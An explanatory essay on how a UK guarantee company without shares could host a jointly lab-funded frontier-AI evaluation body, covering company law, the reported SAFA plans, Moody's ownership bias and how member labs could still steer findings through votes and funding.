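# A guarantee company without shares as host for a jointly funded frontier-AI evaluation body

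## What is a guarantee company, and what would it host?

A company limited by guarantee, or guarantee company, has no shares, so it has members instead of shareholders. Each member promises to pay a fixed sum, often £1, towards the company's debts if it closes down, and owes its creditors nothing more. Charities, sports associations and trade bodies use the form because it lets a group of people or firms run something together without any of them owning part of it.

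The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier labs, have begun to plan a joint body that would set safety standards for those models and might also test them. This work is expensive, and the labs have the money to fund it. But a tester funded by the firms it tests has a reason to go easy on them, and the labs would have more influence over the tester if they also held shares in it. A guarantee company has no shares, so it would remove that source of influence. It is much less clear how it would affect the others, which include votes, board seats, funding and access to the models.

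### The legal form

The form began in the United Kingdom. Under the Companies Act 2006, the main UK statute on companies, a company is limited by guarantee when its members are liable only for the amount they have agreed to contribute if it is wound up. Winding up is the legal process that sells a company's assets, pays its creditors and closes it. Until the early 1980s, founders could set up a guarantee company that also had share capital. The law no longer allows new companies of this kind, and very few of the old ones survive.

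Once registered, a guarantee company is a legal person separate from its members. It can own property, sign contracts, employ people and go to court, and it continues to exist when members join or leave. This gives a body that tests AI models an advantage over a loose consortium. The company would own the test questions and computers, employ the evaluators, and be the party to the agreement under which a lab hands over a model. A lab that left could not take part of the test suite with it, because the suite would belong to the company.

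The £1 comes from the *Model Articles for Private Companies Limited by Guarantee*, a default rule book from 2008 that applies to a new company unless its founders register something different. The promise covers debts that the company took on before the member left, the costs of the winding-up, and any evening-out among the members. It binds a member during membership and for one year afterwards. So a lab that left in March 2027 would still owe £1 if the winding-up began in January 2028, but nothing if it began in April 2028.

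These are tiny sums, and that is the point of them. If a testing body with five member labs failed with debts £4m larger than its assets, the creditors could collect £5 from the members. The guarantee caps the members' risk and does little else. In particular it is not capital: the company sees none of the money while it is alive, so it starts with an empty bank account and has to live on fees, grants or loans. (Whether it may pay any surplus out to its members depends on the country and on the company's own rules.)

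Those rules are the articles, the company's constitution, which divide power between members and directors. A member is a person or organisation on the company's register of members. Under the model articles, anyone who wants to join must apply, and the directors must approve the application. A member can leave on seven days' notice but cannot transfer the membership. A lab therefore could not sell its place to a rival, although whoever bought the lab outright would gain control of its vote. Paying money to the company does not make anyone a member, so a foundation or a government could fund half the budget and have no vote.

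The directors manage the business and may use all the company's powers to do so. The members act mainly by passing resolutions. An ordinary resolution needs more than half of the votes cast, and the model articles let members appoint a director with one. A special resolution needs at least 75%, and members can use it to instruct the directors "to take, or refrain from taking, specified action", but not to invalidate what the directors have already done. In a testing body, the members could in principle forbid the publication of next month's report, but they could not void a decision to publish that the directors made last month.

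Under these defaults, members choose directors, directors admit members, and directors can also appoint further directors. This matters for independence because if a handful of labs found the company, name the first board and adopt the model articles unchanged, the company form does not require them to let anyone else in. Founders who want outside members or independent directors have to write them into the articles.

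The label "guarantee company" reveals little about who is in charge. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure under the ultimate control of ministers, has this form. So do the charity Oxfam, the healthcare company Bupa, with more than 84,000 employees, and the London Internet Exchange, where networks exchange traffic. The big accountancy firms use guarantee companies as umbrella bodies for their international networks.

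The form also exists in Ireland, Australia, Hong Kong, India, Bermuda, Gibraltar, the Gambia and the Canadian provinces of Alberta and Nova Scotia. The United States has no exact counterpart. The closest is the non-stock nonprofit corporation, which is formed under state law, has no shares and may or may not have voting members. This matters because the most advanced plan for a joint body of AI labs is American.

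### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The case for an evaluation body of this kind starts from the argument in Brundage (2026) that people outside the leading AI developers cannot reliably judge whether the developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. Brundage also argues that AI gets less rigorous scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

During 2026, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) became the leading model for filling the gap. FINRA is a private body that regulates US brokers with the industry's own money, under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. In April, a contributor to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, proposed a FINRA for AI. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* took up the structure, suggesting a "frontier AI regulatory organization"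 and citing precedents such as the North American Electric Reliability Corporation and the state bar associations. Every precedent it named answers to a public authority, whether a federal commission, a health department or a state supreme court.

The version that caught on came in July from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for a standards body with federal oversight and a board that would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, the body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, and it would develop the protocols for assessing them. At first, labs would hand over their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, Hassabis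 told the news site Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The money would "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need first-rate staff and a great deal of computing power.

Rivals were surprisingly supportive. Fortune (2026) listed endorsements from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called the idea thoughtful. Gold (2026) reported in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in talks about a joint body by mid-September. However, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against it. OpenAI confirmed the joint work the day after Gold's report, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*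 (2026).

The design then lost its federal half. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* broke the news that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* reports that the labs had wanted a federal overseer, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* adds that Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed the order, and that the White House told the three labs to reach agreement within the industry before the government stepped in any further.

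This change matters most for the choice of legal form. FINRA's independence rests on a public supervisor as well as its own constitution, and public governors must outnumber industry representatives on its board. Even so, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* records a worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest shift over time and pull the board away from public priorities. Without a supervisor, the articles, the board and the funding agreements have to provide the oversight that the supervisor would have provided.

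李 lists four tasks for SAFA: support for third-party tests before a model's release, rules for how labs report safety and security incidents, a way to put the labs' earlier voluntary commitments into practice, and a scheme to certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also run its own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some testing. Some in the group thought CAISI's resources might fall short and wanted to add more tests, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

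Membership was open as well. SAFA would write the standards for which models need evaluation, and the group expected Meta and many open-source developers to fall outside the first round. Stan notes that the body's enforcement powers were still undefined. The group had discussed candidates for the top posts, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of the AI testing non-profit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list, but Christiano's seat on a board tied to one of the founding labs is an early sign of how few people are qualified.

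Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In remarks carried by The Straits Times, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who gets to write them. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group with some of the same founders, doubted that another organisation would solve much and suggested that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies to respond to public worry.

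The press accounts of SAFA do not specify a legal form, a formula for sharing the cost or a settled board, and none of them mentions a guarantee company. News of the plan also seems to have stopped after the end of September. The guarantee company is therefore an option that the founders of such a body could choose in Britain or in another country that has the form. Neither SAFA nor any similar body is reported to have chosen it. SAFA may also end up writing standards and leaving the testing to others. Independence would be harder to protect in the kind of body Hassabis had in mind in July, which would test the models of the labs that pay for it.

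### Five labs and one finding

In an invented example, five labs, A to E, set up an evaluation body as an English guarantee company. All five are members, and the body tests their models. It spends £50m a year, which the labs contribute in unequal amounts, and holds £10m in reserves, enough for a little over ten weeks.

| Lab | Yearly payment | Share of budget | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £20m | 40% | 1 |
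| B | £12m | 24% | 1 |
| C | £10m | 20% | 1 |
| D | £5m | 10% | 1 |
| E | £3m | 6% | 1 |

By default, UK law gives each member of a company without shares one vote, so Lab A pays nearly seven times as much as Lab E for the same vote.

Suppose Lab A is about to release a model, and the body wants to know whether the model can break into company computer networks. The body's conclusion, together with the evidence, is a finding. A lab steers a finding when its influence changes what the body tests, how the body judges the results, or what the body publishes and when, for reasons other than accuracy or legitimate confidentiality. This can happen at six stages.

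1. The choice of what to test. The body cannot test everything, so somebody decides that this quarter's effort goes into network break-ins and that some other danger waits. A lab usually knows where its own model is weak, and it can argue for a different priority. The same goes for thresholds. If the body decides which models are capable enough to need a test, a line drawn slightly too high leaves Lab A's model out altogether.

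2. Access. It makes a great difference whether the evaluators get the final version of the model or an earlier one, whether they can switch off its safeguards, and how long they have. Under a voluntary promise to share models "up to" 30 days before release, a lab that handed its model over three days before launch would, on the face of it, have kept its word.

3. The method and the pass mark. Say the evaluators build a set of practice networks and let the model attack each one ten times. The model succeeds on one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent of one another. Measured by the average attempt, its success rate is 10%. If the body counts a network as broken when any of the ten attempts works, the expected rate is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With a pass mark of 20%, the model passes by the first measure and fails badly by the second. Experts could defend either one, which is what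 makes this stage such a comfortable place to apply pressure.

4. The judgement of results. Scores seldom speak for themselves. The logs might show that the model got into several networks through a hole that the evaluators had left open by accident, and someone has to decide whether those break-ins count. Someone also has to choose between "moderate" and "serious" in the summary, which is the part that most people will read.

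5. Publication and timing. The body can publish everything, a summary, or nothing. A report that comes out a week before the launch can change whether customers buy the model and whether regulators look into it. Six weeks after the launch, the same report is mostly history.

6. The later treatment of the body and its staff. Lab A might cut next year's payment from £20m to £12m, offer worse access to its next model, or hire away the lead evaluator. All this comes too late to alter the finding that caused it. But the staff can see it coming, and they will have it in mind when they choose what to test next.

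Not every intervention at these stages is steering. Lab A's engineers may be the only people who know that a software fault spoiled half of the test runs, so the body should listen to them. A request to leave a working attack out of the published report protects the public, but a request to delay the report until after the launch for commercial reasons is steering. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, since a lab could say "we need two more weeks to check the logs" in either case.

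The stages also differ in how much evidence they leave. Pressure over a draft report produces successive drafts that someone can compare later. If the body drops a topic from its plans at the start of the year, there may be no record beyond a line in the minutes, and no result whose absence anyone would notice. Company law also governs some stages more than others. Members who want to change a test or stop a report must instruct or replace the directors, which requires one another's votes, but Lab A can delay handing over its model without a vote.

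## What do member labs lose when there are no shares?

If the five labs had registered their evaluation body as an ordinary company with shares, and had bought those shares in proportion to their yearly payments, Lab A would own 40% of the organisation that tests its models. The table compares that company with a guarantee company that uses the model articles and has the same five members and the same £10m in reserves.

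| Right | Company with shares | Guarantee company |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends | Lab A receives 40p of every £1 the company pays out | The model articles neither provide for dividends nor forbid them |
| Gain on sale | Lab A can sell its shares for more than it paid | Lab A has nothing to sell |
| Transfer of a stake | The shares can pass to a buyer | A lab can leave but cannot pass on its place |
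| Votes | Usually one per share, so Lab A has 40% | One per member, so Lab A has 20% |
| Takeover | A buyer of more than half the shares gains control | A newcomer needs the directors' approval |
| Surplus if the body closes | Lab A receives £4m and Lab E £0.6m | Probably £2m for each lab, unless the articles send the money elsewhere |

These sums are small for a frontier lab, but a successful testing body could become valuable. Suppose it began selling tests to outside developers, made £10m a year in profit from them, and a buyer offered 20 times that profit. The share company would be worth £200m and Lab A's stake £80m. Lab A would then have a reason to prefer many quick tests to a few thorough ones, even if it had no worries about its own models. In the guarantee company, nobody could sell a claim on future profits.

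Shares also make it possible to buy the tester, whereas a guarantee company has no shares to bid for. A sixth lab, or an investment fund with money in several labs, could buy out Labs A and B and hold 64% of the votes. The directors of a private company can often refuse to register a new shareholder, but Labs A and B could use their 64% to replace the directors before selling. A similar case arose in 1984, when Security Pacific Bank proposed to buy Duff and Phelps, then the fourth-largest credit rating agency. *Does it matter who owns Moody's* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) recounts that the Federal Reserve Board ruled that Duff and Phelps would have to stop publishing ratings after such a merger, because the bank would in effect be rating its own borrowers.

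Careful founders could get most of this from a share company by issuing one share to each lab and forbidding dividends and transfers. The guarantee form mainly gives them a better starting point, and it stops a later board from raising money by issuing shares.

### The gap in section 37

Section 37 of the Companies Act 2006 makes void any provision that gives a person a right to share in a guarantee company's divisible profits "otherwise than as a member". It does not cover profits that go to members. Many people nevertheless believe that a guarantee company cannot share its profits with its members at all, and *Companies limited by guarantee*, a guide from the accountancy body ACCA for its students and members, rules out dividends altogether.

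Section 37 does nearly the opposite of what an evaluation body needs. It would void an outside investor's right to a tenth of future profits in return for £10m for computers, but it would not stop the five labs from writing a yearly profit share for themselves into the articles.

Practitioners differ on whether members can share in a guarantee company's profits. Company Law Club's *Companies Limited by Guarantee* describes "most" such companies, but not all, as not-for-profit. Rapid Formations' *Can a company limited by guarantee pay dividends*, from a firm that registers companies, agrees with ACCA that members cannot receive a dividend, but adds that the law has no blanket ban on sharing surplus income with them in other ways. The rules on company names are better evidence that the law does not prohibit dividends in every guarantee company. They give a privilege to guarantee companies whose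 articles prohibit dividends, and that condition would be pointless if the law already prohibited them everywhere.

Irish law also does not forbid members of a guarantee company to share profits as members. The Irish Statute Book's *Prohibition on certain provisions in constitution, etc. and issuing of shares* repeats the rule against profit rights for non-members, makes it an offence for a guarantee company to issue shares, and voids any attempt to divide the business into "shares or interests" under another name.

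Under section 107 of the Insolvency Act 1986, any surplus left after a company's debts are paid in a voluntary winding-up goes to its members, unless the articles provide otherwise. The *Model Articles for Private Companies Limited by Guarantee* do not, so the members of a company that adopts them unchanged would receive any surplus. Counsel's *Latest cases* reports a dispute over the surplus of the Edgware Constitutional Club, which was a members' club and not a guarantee company. An association to which the club was affiliated claimed the money, but the court held that the club's rules and section 107 together required the liquidator to pay it to the members.

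If the evaluation body closed with its £10m intact, the labs would presumably take £2m each. Lab E would get back two-thirds of a year's payment but Lab A only a tenth, so the smallest payer would gain the most from closure relative to what it paid.

### Closing the gap

The simplest remedy is for the founders to write a non-distribution clause into the articles. This requires the company to spend its income on its purposes and forbids it from paying profits to members. A second clause sends any surplus on closure to another organisation with similar aims. ACCA notes that the articles of guarantee companies generally ban profit distributions, which may explain why so many people think the law does.

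The members can remove a clause of this kind by special resolution, which four of the five labs could pass. The clause also doesn't stop the body from returning money less visibly. If the body ended the year with £5m to spare, it could cut the next year's payments by £5m. That is reasonable if every lab benefits in proportion to what it paid, but it looks much more like a private dividend if Lab A gets the whole reduction.

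Some guarantee companies have another reason to keep the clause, because it lets them leave "Limited" off their names. *The Company, Limited Liability Partnership and Business (Names and Trading Disclosures) Regulations* (2015) set the conditions. The company's purposes must be the promotion or regulation of commerce, art, science, education, religion, charity or a profession, and anything incidental to those purposes. Its articles must direct all income to its purposes and prohibit dividends and returns of capital. On closure, its assets must go to a body with similar purposes or to a charitable one. An evaluation body could plausibly meet these conditions as a promoter of science or a regulator of commerce. But a member may receive the assets, so the founders would need to name a recipient that no lab controls.

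If its members voted to pay themselves dividends, a new evaluation body would break the conditions for leaving "Limited" out of its name, but it would risk little more than having to add the word. Under section 64 of the Companies Act, the government may direct the company to make the change and must give it at least 28 days to do so. The company and its officers face fines only if they ignore the direction. The *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* describe a stricter rule, which makes it an offence to amend the articles in a way that breaks the conditions, but that rule covers companies that gained their exemption under older Acts.

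An asset lock gives firmer protection when it is statutory. Co-operatives UK's *Asset lock provisions* defines the lock as a device in a company's constitution that stops members from taking the assets left over, and lists charities and community interest companies among the organisations with statutory locks. Charity status is the stricter of the two. A charity must exist only for charitable purposes and for the public benefit, and in England and Wales a charitable company needs the Charity Commission's consent before it changes its purposes or lets its members benefit. The founders' difficulty would be persuading the Commission at the start that testing commercial products with their makers' money serves the public and not mainly the makers. Charity status would also impose duties on the labs as members.

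A community interest company, or CIC, is a company that exists to benefit a community and answers to its own regulator. It can take the guarantee form with the usual £1 promise. The template *Community Interest Company Limited by Guarantee Articles of Association* contains a lock that founders must include and cannot water down. It follows the regulations' *Provisions Prescribed for the Memorandum or Articles of a Community Interest Company*, which forbid the company to transfer assets for less than their full value, with a few exceptions. A blog post from the regulator's office, *Asset locked body mystery revealed* (2019), sets out what remains possible:

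- a sale at full market value;
- a transfer to an asset-locked body that the articles name;
- a transfer to another asset-locked body, if the regulator consents;
- a transfer that benefits the community.

Any surplus on closure also goes to an asset-locked body. If the articles do not name one, the regulator helps decide where the money goes, according to the *Community interest companies guidance chapters*. The guidance also says that funders tend to view CICs in the guarantee form more favourably, which could help an evaluation body that wanted money from foundations as well as from the labs.

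*Community interest companies*, by the accountancy body ICAEW, explains that an organisation fails the community interest test, which a CIC must pass, if it benefits only the members of a particular body. A tester that sent confidential reports to five labs and published nothing would have trouble passing, but it would have a much better case if it published its findings. The labs would therefore put the company's CIC status at risk if they pushed it too far towards secrecy.

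No asset lock stops the body from trading with its members, though. A lab that also rents out computing power could sell the body £15m of it a year at the market price. The lock would allow this because the body would receive full value for its money. Such a contract could be worth far more to the lab than a dividend.

### What ownership did to Moody's ratings

Credit rating agencies offer the best evidence on whether equity in an assessor biases its judgements. The agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, and an agency's shareholders sometimes also own shares in the companies it grades. Moody's, one of the two largest agencies, was a division of another company until it was listed separately on the stock market in October 2000. Over the next decade, two investment firms held large stakes in it, with Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway owning 16.4% on average and Davis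 Selected Advisors 6.9%.

Kedia and colleagues asked whether Moody's favoured companies in which Berkshire or Davis had invested. They took 9,550 new bonds issued by 972 companies between 2001 and 2010, and compared Moody's rating of each bond with the rating from its rival S&P. A bond's riskiness should have affected both ratings, so the comparison removes much of the ordinary variation. Of these bonds, 927 came from companies that had each made up at least 0.25% of Berkshire's or Davis's portfolio for the previous four quarters. By then, the investor had also held at least 5% of Moody's for three years.

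On those bonds, Moody's was more generous than S&P by an extra 0.467 notches (steps on the rating scale), after adjusting for the company's size, debts and other features. That difference is small, but each extra notch from Moody's went with an interest rate about 0.26 percentage points lower. For the average bond of $325m, 0.467 notches therefore corresponds to roughly $400,000 less interest a year.

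Several details point to ownership as the cause. The advantage was larger for Berkshire's companies (0.588 notches) than for those of Davis (0.45 notches), which owned less of Moody's. Companies connected to shorter-term large shareholders got no detectable advantage. When both agencies made the same downgrade to a related company's bond, Moody's made it 71 days later than S&P. Before the listing, Moody's had not favored companies that Berkshire or Davis already owned.

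A less troubling explanation is that Moody's knew more about these companies. If so, the ones it favoured should have had a lower estimated risk of default, and changes in its ratings should have moved the price of insurance against default by more than usual. The researchers found neither pattern. They could not check the ratings against actual defaults, because none of the related new bonds defaulted within two years.

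The study did not establish how a shareholder's interest influenced the analysts. A Moody's spokesman told the Financial Times that ownership had "absolutely no bearing on our ratings actions" (Alloway 2014, *Moody's in new conflict of interest claim*). Rajgopal, one of the researchers, called the evidence statistical and circumstantial, and acknowledged that the favouritism might be subconscious. One counter-example is that Moody's cut Berkshire's own rating two notches from the top grade in April 2009 (McIntyre 2009, *Buffett & Berkshire*).

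Later work supports the finding. The published version, *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017), confirmed the result against ratings from Fitch, the third-largest agency. It found only weak evidence of a similar bias at S&P, whose parent company had a large shareholder for much less time. *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls* compared the ratings of Berkshire's companies with an estimate of how they would have moved without the connection. It put the inflation at nearly two notches by 2005, after which it gradually faded. Estimates of half a notch and nearly two notches are far apart, so the studies are better evidence that the bias existed than of how large it was.

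A similar bias appeared in ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct, known as ESG ratings. In *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, Tang, Yan and Yao (2025) studied companies that shared a major shareholder with the rating agency KLD. When a change in KLD's ownership created such a link, KLD raised the company's rating while other agencies did not change theirs. Companies that began with high KLD ratings later performed worse. Tang and colleagues warn that they studied a single agency over a fairly short period and could not determine which mechanism was responsible.

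The five labs' case is worse than that of Moody's in one respect, because Lab A would itself be the company under test, whereas Berkshire owned shares in the companies that Moody's rated. It is better in another, because part of the trouble at Moody's came from the pursuit of profit, and the labs' tester makes none. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2014), in *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings*, found that after the listing Moody's became more generous to bond issuers in general, compared with S&P. A company without shares has no share price for its managers to raise and no stock options to reward them with. If it also has a non-distribution clause, this source of leniency should be much weaker.

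Without shares, member labs would still have a motive to seek mild findings. Berkshire's stake in Moody's gave it possible influence over a rating, but it stood to gain from a kind rating because it also owned part of the rated company, which could then borrow more cheaply. Lab A would gain from a mild finding by selling its model, whether or not it owned any of the tester. The guarantee form therefore removes one means of influence but leaves the reason for using it. Other means, such as fees, can be enough. Kellogg School of Management (2024) describes evidence of inflated ESG ratings after credit rating agencies bought ESG raters. The credit rating agencies already earned fees from companies that the ESG raters assessed, and those companies needed no shares in the agencies or the raters to be valuable clients.

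### Who pays if a lab sues?

Suppose the body reports that Lab A's model can break into company networks. Lab A's customers cancel their contracts, and Lab A sues the body for negligence and wins £30m, but the body has only £10m.

Section 74 of the *Insolvency Act 1986* limits each member's contribution to the promised £1, so Lab A would recover only part of its £30m and share the loss with the landlord, the suppliers and anyone else the body owed. (If the labs had voted themselves a profit share and not yet received it, that claim would rank behind those of outside creditors.)

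A share company would not necessarily let creditors collect more from members, because shareholders owe nothing further once they have paid for their shares in full. But labs that bought £50m of shares would have put in £50m at the start, and company law restricts how a company can return that capital. A guarantee company has to build its reserves from yearly payments or gifts.

The £1 cap is a large part of what makes membership acceptable to the labs. Without it, Lab E could owe millions because of a report on a rival's model. The cap also protects the findings, because members who had to pay damages would have a legitimate reason to read every report before publication and ask the evaluators to remove the risky parts.

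The drawback is that the body faces a lawsuit alone. A legal defence costing £3m would use up 30% of its reserves before any ruling, and the directors might then have to ask the labs for more money while one of those labs was suing. Lab A might influence a finding even without a strong case. A letter from its lawyers might be enough to make cautious directors, afraid for the budget, change "serious" to "moderate" in the summary.

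Creditors can also restore the labs' influence. A landlord or bank that knows the members are liable for only £5 between them may ask one of the labs to guarantee a lease or loan. A lab that agrees gains influence over the body without any mention of it in the articles.

The founders could raise the guarantee, since the law sets no upper limit, as UK Corporator's *Maximum amount of members' contribution* notes. If each lab promised £5m, creditors could receive up to £25m. But the body could not use the money to defend itself, because the labs would owe it only if the body were wound up. The promise lapses a year after a lab leaves, so a lab that expected a large claim could resign and might be free of its guarantee before judgment. A larger guarantee would also give the labs a reason again to check reports for legal risk.

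Insurance fits the problem better, provided it covers the body as well as its directors. The model articles let the directors buy insurance for themselves at the company's expense, and let the company reimburse them for certain liabilities out of its own assets. Neither provision covers a claim against the body, and the promise to reimburse directors is worth little once those assets are gone. The body would need a separate policy for claims about its professional work, and the founders would have to make sure it covered claims by members, who are the most likely claimants. An insurer might want lawyers to review reports before publication. That would make the reports more cautious, but the insurer, unlike a member lab, would not be selling the model under evaluation.

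The body would still need reserves for whatever the policy excluded and for the months before an insurer paid. If it set aside £5m a year, a tenth of its budget, it would have £30m after four years. Members who could vote to share out a fund of that size would be tempted to do so, so the case for a statutory asset lock grows with the reserves.

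## What can members still decide by vote?

The five labs own no part of the evaluation body, but they are its only members, and members can vote even in a company without shares. Company Law Club's *What is a company limited by guarantee* notes that in most guarantee companies the members can appoint and remove the directors, which gives them "ultimate control over the company". Few of the labs' powers as members directly affect the body's findings. Most concern who sits on the board, which makes nearly all other decisions.

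### The voting arithmetic

Under the *Companies Act 2006*, the default of one vote per member applies whether the members vote by show of hands, in a counted poll or in writing. If every lab votes, the majorities of more than half and at least 75% come out like this:

| Member labs | Votes to pass an ordinary resolution | Votes to pass a special resolution | Votes to block a special resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
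| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

The row for three labs matters because SAFA has three founders. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were the only members of a guarantee company, any two of them could remove a director, but each could veto a change to the articles. Admitting a fourth lab would remove that safeguard, even though a wider membership might seem to increase independence. Any three of the four could then remove a director or change the articles.

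At a meeting, only the votes cast count, so an absence can lower the number of votes needed to pass a resolution. Suppose Lab A stays away while the other four labs discuss the tests of its model. Three of those four make exactly 75%, so three labs can pass a special resolution that would need four if all five labs voted. For a written resolution, the majority is a share of all the votes that members could have cast, so a lab that does not respond has in effect voted no.

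### Appointing and removing directors

Three of the five labs can appoint a director by ordinary resolution. The *Model Articles for Private Companies Limited by Guarantee* set no upper limit on the size of the board, so those three could leave five independent directors in place and appoint six of their own. They could do this in writing, without a meeting, and the sitting directors would have no right to a hearing.

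Removing a director takes longer. Section 168 of the Companies Act, *Resolution to remove director*, lets members do it by ordinary resolution before the director's term ends, whatever any agreement between the company and the director may provide. A five-year contract would therefore not keep an independent chair in office, although the chair might be owed compensation. The law firm Clarkslegal describes the power as "sacrosanct" and considers any attempt to exclude it in the articles unenforceable. (Weighted votes can blunt it.)

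The members must hold a meeting to remove a director under section 168. According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, this requirement is meant to protect the director's right to be heard. Under section 169, the director gets a copy of the notice, may speak at the meeting, and can normally have a written defence sent to every member. These rights protect a director more in a company with thousands of members than they would here, where the audience would be five labs and at least three might already have made up their minds. The labs would have to hear the director out, but they would not have to give a reason for the removal.

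Any one lab can require the directors to call a meeting, because the *Companies Act 2006* gives that right to members with at least 5% of the votes and each lab has 20%. A lab can also make the company circulate a statement of up to 1,000 words about the business of the meeting, and could use it to criticise the evaluators' methods.

Suppose that on 1 March Lab A asks for a meeting and gives the 28 days' notice required for a removal. The directors have until 22 March to call the meeting and can set it for up to 28 days after that, so a reluctant board can delay it until 19 April. If the board refuses to call the meeting, Lab A can call it and recover its expenses from the company, which deducts them from the defaulting directors' fees. A friendly board could move much faster, because a private company needs to give only 14 days' notice of a meeting, and Lab A's 28-day notice still counts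 as properly given if the company then chooses an earlier date. Notice shorter than 14 days requires the consent of members with 90% of the votes, which means all five labs.

Removing directors by vote can take up to seven weeks, while Hassabis proposed that labs hand over their models for 30 days before release. Directors who knew on 1 March that they might lose their seats in April could finish the report and publish it before the vote. A removal vote is therefore a poor way to stop the finding that provoked it, but it can strongly affect the next one.

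Under the model articles, being a member does not entitle a lab to inspect the company's records, but the members can grant access by ordinary resolution. Three labs could vote to give themselves access to the test logs for the other two labs' models, unless the agreements under which those two labs supplied the models prevented it. The same majority can lift the rule that stops directors from voting on transactions in which they have an interest.

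### Directing the board and rewriting the articles

Four of the five labs can pass a special resolution ordering the board to drop a planned test, delay a report or change a pass mark.

Such an order would be hard to hide. The notice of the meeting must include the text of a special resolution, and Herrington Carmichael, another law firm, notes that companies must file their special resolutions at Companies House, the UK's public company registry. A resolution that forbade the directors to publish a report on Lab A's model would embarrass everyone who voted for it. Removing a director is easier, and it also reveals less, since the registry shows that the director has left but not why.

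Changing the articles also takes a special resolution, and the change lasts longer than a single instruction. If the articles required the body to publish every finding or keep a majority of independent directors, four labs could delete those rules unless the founders had entrenched them.

Three labs could build a 75% majority by using their ordinary majority to take over the board, which decides on applications for membership. The new board could then admit three friendly organisations, perhaps companies from the labs' own groups, which would give the labs and their allies six of the eight votes. Directors who admitted members for that purpose would risk breaching their duties, and a court might intervene, but the model articles don't prevent it.

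### How to avoid voting on a finding

Suppose the body reports that Lab A's model can break into company networks and calls the danger "serious". Labs B and C expect similar results when their models take the same test in the summer. The three labs could change the summer's findings without proposing a resolution about any finding.

Lab A would ask for a meeting to remove three of the five directors and appoint replacements. The request would need to state only the general nature of the business, and Lab A could cite costs or the need for fresh leadership. After the vote, the new directors would hold a board majority and could make ordinary management decisions. They might not renew the chief evaluator's contract. They might score models on the average attempt instead of on whether any of ten attempts succeeds, which would cut a score of about 65% to 10%. They might also test for network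 break-ins every second year to free up money for testing other dangers.

Each decision could have a respectable reason, and some might be right. The original report on Lab A would stay on the website unchanged. No vote to suppress it would have taken place, so an outsider looking for one would find nothing.

The members may be able to influence the directors without holding a vote to remove them. Directors know that they depend on the labs' goodwill to keep their seats, and they may take this into account when they approve the testing plan. The threat is realistic, since the members of Nominet, the guarantee company that runs the .uk internet domain, voted out its chair and other directors in 2021.

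### When does the law treat a member as being in control?

A UK company without shares can still have people with significant control over it, and it must report them to Companies House, which has kept the register itself since November 2025. The government's guidance, *Register of People with Significant Control* (2025), applies the rules to guarantee companies "in just the same way" as to companies with shares.

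Schedule 1A of the *Companies Act 2006* lists the conditions, any one of which is enough:

- a holding of more than 25% of the shares, which in a guarantee company means a right to more than 25% of the profits or capital;
- more than 25% of the votes;
- the right to appoint or remove a majority of the board;
- significant influence or control by some other route;
- significant influence or control over a trust or firm that itself meets one of these conditions.

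If the articles forbid any distribution of profits or capital, nobody can meet the condition about shares, so votes and influence matter most. The voting condition requires more than 25% of the votes, so no lab meets it if there are five labs with 20% each or four with exactly 25% each. If there are three, each has a third of the votes and meets it.

Alliances can also count. If Labs A and B agree to cast all or nearly all their votes together in a way fixed in advance, each counts as holding 40%. The agreement does not have to be legally binding, and a custom or understanding is enough. One-off arrangements do not count, so three labs that voted together once to remove a chair would not meet the test on that basis.

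The condition about influence can apply even to a lab with few votes. The *Statutory guidance on the meaning of “significant influence or control” over companies* (2026) describes significant influence as the ability to ensure that a company generally does what a person wants. The person need not be seeking an economic benefit from the company's activities, so the description fits a lab that wants mild findings rather than dividends. One of the examples is someone outside the board whom the directors regularly consult and whose views influence their decisions. Being a supplier or customer is not enough on its own, but it can count alongside other opportunities for influence. Lab A, with one vote in five, might therefore qualify if it supplied the body's computers and the directors regularly deferred to it.

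The register could omit a lab that has significant voting power, because it names only individuals and certain kinds of organisation, including UK companies and companies listed on specified American markets. If an unlisted American lab held a third of the votes directly, the evaluation body could not report the lab itself. It would have to look for a person or a reportable organisation with a majority stake in the lab, and there might not be one.

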